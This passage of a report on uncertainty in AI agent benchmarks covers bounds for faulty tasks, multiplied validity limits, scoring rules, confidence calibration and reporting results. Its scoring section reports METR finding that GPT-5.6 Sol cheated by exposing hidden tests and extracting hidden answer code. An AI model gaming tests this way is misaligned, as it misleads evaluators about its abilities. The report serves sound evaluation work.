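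Adding responses doesn't remove differences in strictness between graders, so with more data the ordinary interval narrows around one grader's opinion. Using three graders and three prompts would have cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. Even then, all three graders might make the same mistake. Messing's method measures how much graders vary, and he leaves checking their accuracy to comparisons with known answers.

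### Bounds when some tasks are faulty

An audit may show roughly how many tasks are faulty but not how the faults affected a particular model. The evaluator can still calculate limits on the model's real performance without guessing what happened on those tasks.

Let q be the observed pass rate and d the share of faulty tasks. If the model passed every faulty task, those passes make up d of the total and only q − d came from sound tasks. If it failed every faulty task, all its passes came from sound ones. Sound tasks make up 1 − d of the battery, so the pass rate on them, r, must satisfy

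(q − d) / (1 − d) ≤ r ≤ q / (1 − d)

Any limit below 0 becomes 0, and any limit above 1 becomes 1.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and the best model passed 80.3% of all the tasks. The lower limit on its pass rate for the sound tasks is (0.803 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 72%, which assumes it passed every broken one. The upper limit is 100%, because the model passed 587 tasks and only about 512 are sound. It must therefore have passed at least about 75 broken tasks. The lower limit is 73% with the agents' count of broken tasks and 70% with the engineers', so it isn't very sensitive to the audit's uncertainty.

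A range of 72% to 100% is too wide to rank the leading models, but it does show progress. Eight months earlier, the best pass rate was 23.3%, which corresponds to at most 33% on the sound tasks. The best pass rate on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 38 points, whatever the models did on the broken ones. The bounds don't correct for copied solutions, so part of the rise could reflect better retrieval.

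Unlike a confidence interval, these limits wouldn't narrow with more runs, and the calculation gives no reason to think that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends. Anyone who knows which tasks are faulty and how the model did on each task can leave out the faulty ones and doesn't need the limits.

The example team has to avoid counting the same fault twice. The error rates the engineers measured already include mistakes caused by overly strict or weak tests, so the bounds should cover only faults that would have misled the engineers too, such as a wrong accounting rule that everyone accepted. If 2% of the tasks have such faults, applying the formula to both ends of the 50% to 75% interval widens it to 49% to 77%.

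### Can the validity of each stage be multiplied?

Caban proposes summarising uncertainty about correctness in one number. He gives each stage of an evaluation a validity between 0 and 1: V₁ for how well the tasks represent the ability, V₂ for how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ for how well the grader's verdicts agree with an independent standard. He then sets an upper limit on the validity of the whole:

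V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the limit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban advises that a benchmark with a limit of 0.5 or less be independently validated before it is used for consequential deployment decisions.

The product is right only if failures at different stages are independent. Suppose that out of 100 results, 30 have a bad task, 20 a bad simulation and 25 a bad verdict. If these problems are independent, about 42 results have none of them. But a confusing task may also confuse the simulated user and the grader. If the problems overlap as much as possible, 70 results are free of them, so 42 isn't an upper limit. If they never overlap, only 25 are. Caban warns that true validity may be lower than the product when models from one provider share biases at every stage. Overlapping failures can also make it higher than the product.

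The inputs are also hard to combine. V₁ can be a share of tasks, while V₃ is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, so their product isn't a share of anything. For SWE-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.59 because better tests changed the rank of 41% of the agents on a leaderboard. That isn't the share of tasks that failed to measure the ability, and the audit that produced the 41% figure found weak tests in only 5% to 8% of tasks.

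Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and doesn't calculate a total for any of the four benchmarks he examines. Three of them use fixed rules as graders, so there is no second grader to measure agreement with for V₃, and nobody has published the comparison needed for the fourth. The formula is still a useful reminder that a good grader can't make up for bad tasks. A team that wants a number can check every stage on one random sample of results and count how many have no problem at any stage. This accounts for any overlap between problems at different stages without a formula.

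### Scoring conventions

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended mostly on how it counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

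| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval for its standard method doesn't include either of the other two estimates, because an interval covers only chance variation under a given scoring rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" wouldn't know that a different rule gives a value more than 20 times as high.

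Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed. Discarding them assumes that the remaining attempts are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice of rule should depend on the decision the results will inform. A firm that needs an agent to respect its instructions has good reason to count cheating as failure. An official worried about what the model could do should treat those attempts as missing data and ask for new ones with the loopholes closed.

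Ordinary batteries involve similar choices. In 20 of the example model's failed runs, the $4 budget ran out before it submitted a repair. Counting these runs as failures gives 60%, the share of tasks the model completes within that budget. Leaving them out gives 120 of 180, or 67%, its success rate when it submits a repair. Both figures are accurate, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can pick whichever suits it. The team should choose its main scoring rule before the first run and report the results under the alternatives as well.

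### Asking the model how sure it is

An average score over 200 tasks is little help to a programmer who wants to know whether one particular repair works. The model could state its confidence in each repair, and the battery could test whether that confidence is reliable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to add this to its guidance. It reports that most agents the researchers tested could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail.

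After the model submits each repair, when the question can no longer affect the work, the team could ask for the probability that the repair will pass. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 if the repair passes and 0.81 if it fails.

This rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of passing is p and the model states c, its expected score is

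p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the other is smallest when c equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by sounding more or less confident than the evidence justifies.

Suppose three models each pass 120 of the 200 tasks.

| Stated confidence | Passes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every task | 120 of 200 | 0.36 |
| 60% on every task | 120 of 200 | 0.24 |
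| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the others | 90 of 100 and 30 of 100 | 0.15 |

The model that always reports 60% is well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, but it doesn't help the firm decide which repairs to check. The model in the last row is also well calibrated, and it separates likely successes from likely failures, so the firm could send the 100 doubtful repairs to an engineer, who would find 70 of the 80 bad ones.

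Grading errors distort this measure badly, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the grader wrongly fails it. A model that reported 100% confidence in every correct repair and 0% in every incorrect one should score zero. On the example battery, it would score about 0.07, because the tests would give the wrong verdict on about 14 of the 200 tasks. The Princeton researchers saw the same effect on τ-bench. When they used only a verified subset of tasks without known grading errors, the agents' measured self-knowledge improved in almost every case. The team should therefore score confidence against engineers' verdicts where it has them.

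### Writing the result

Decision makers need to know how strong the evidence behind an interval is, as well as how wide the interval is. Wilson and colleagues describe some agreement among risk researchers that a probability is more useful with a plain judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. For the example battery, the evidence about the tests is fairly strong, because engineers checked 200 repairs by hand. The evidence about grouping is weak until the team measures the correlation instead of assuming it.

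A results paragraph for the example model might read:

> The model passed 120 of 200 repair tasks (60%), with one attempt at each and a limit of $4 per attempt. After correcting for measured errors in the tests, we estimate that 63% of its repairs were right (95% interval 50% to 75%). The interval accounts for the choice of tasks, their grouping in 40 programs and uncertainty about the tests' error rates. It assumes a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same program. It does not account for faults that our engineers would also have missed. If 2% of the tasks have such faults, the range is 49% to 77%. Twenty attempts ran out of budget and count as failures. If they had all passed, the uncorrected score would be 70%. A rival model passed 160 of the same tasks, a lead that these uncertainties are unlikely to reverse. We cannot tell from this result whether the model is below the 65%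 safety threshold.

So many qualifications would bury the finding if the paragraph didn't say what depends on them, because a busy official couldn't tell a serious doubt from a formality. The last two sentences prevent this by naming the decisions. The firm can choose the rival model and ignore the rest of the paragraph, and the official learns that the score can't settle the safety question.

METR similarly rejected all three time horizons in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Readers can see that the conclusion doesn't rest on the disputed measurement, though it rests partly on scores OpenAI supplied. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post, and said the review had not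 changed its conclusions.

Stating the decision also shows whether more precision is worth paying for. If the example model's score follows a bell curve and the team has no other information, the chance that the model is above the 65% threshold is about 7% using the simplest figures (60% with a standard error of 3.5 points) and about 36% using the corrected ones. The earlier estimate of $19,000 to settle the question assumed independent tasks and perfect tests. If the corrected estimate stayed at 63%, the team would need about 4,000 tasks in groups of five to bring the top of the interval below 65%, even with perfect grading. At $200 a task, that would cost $800,000, which makes the case for adding the safeguards instead much stronger.
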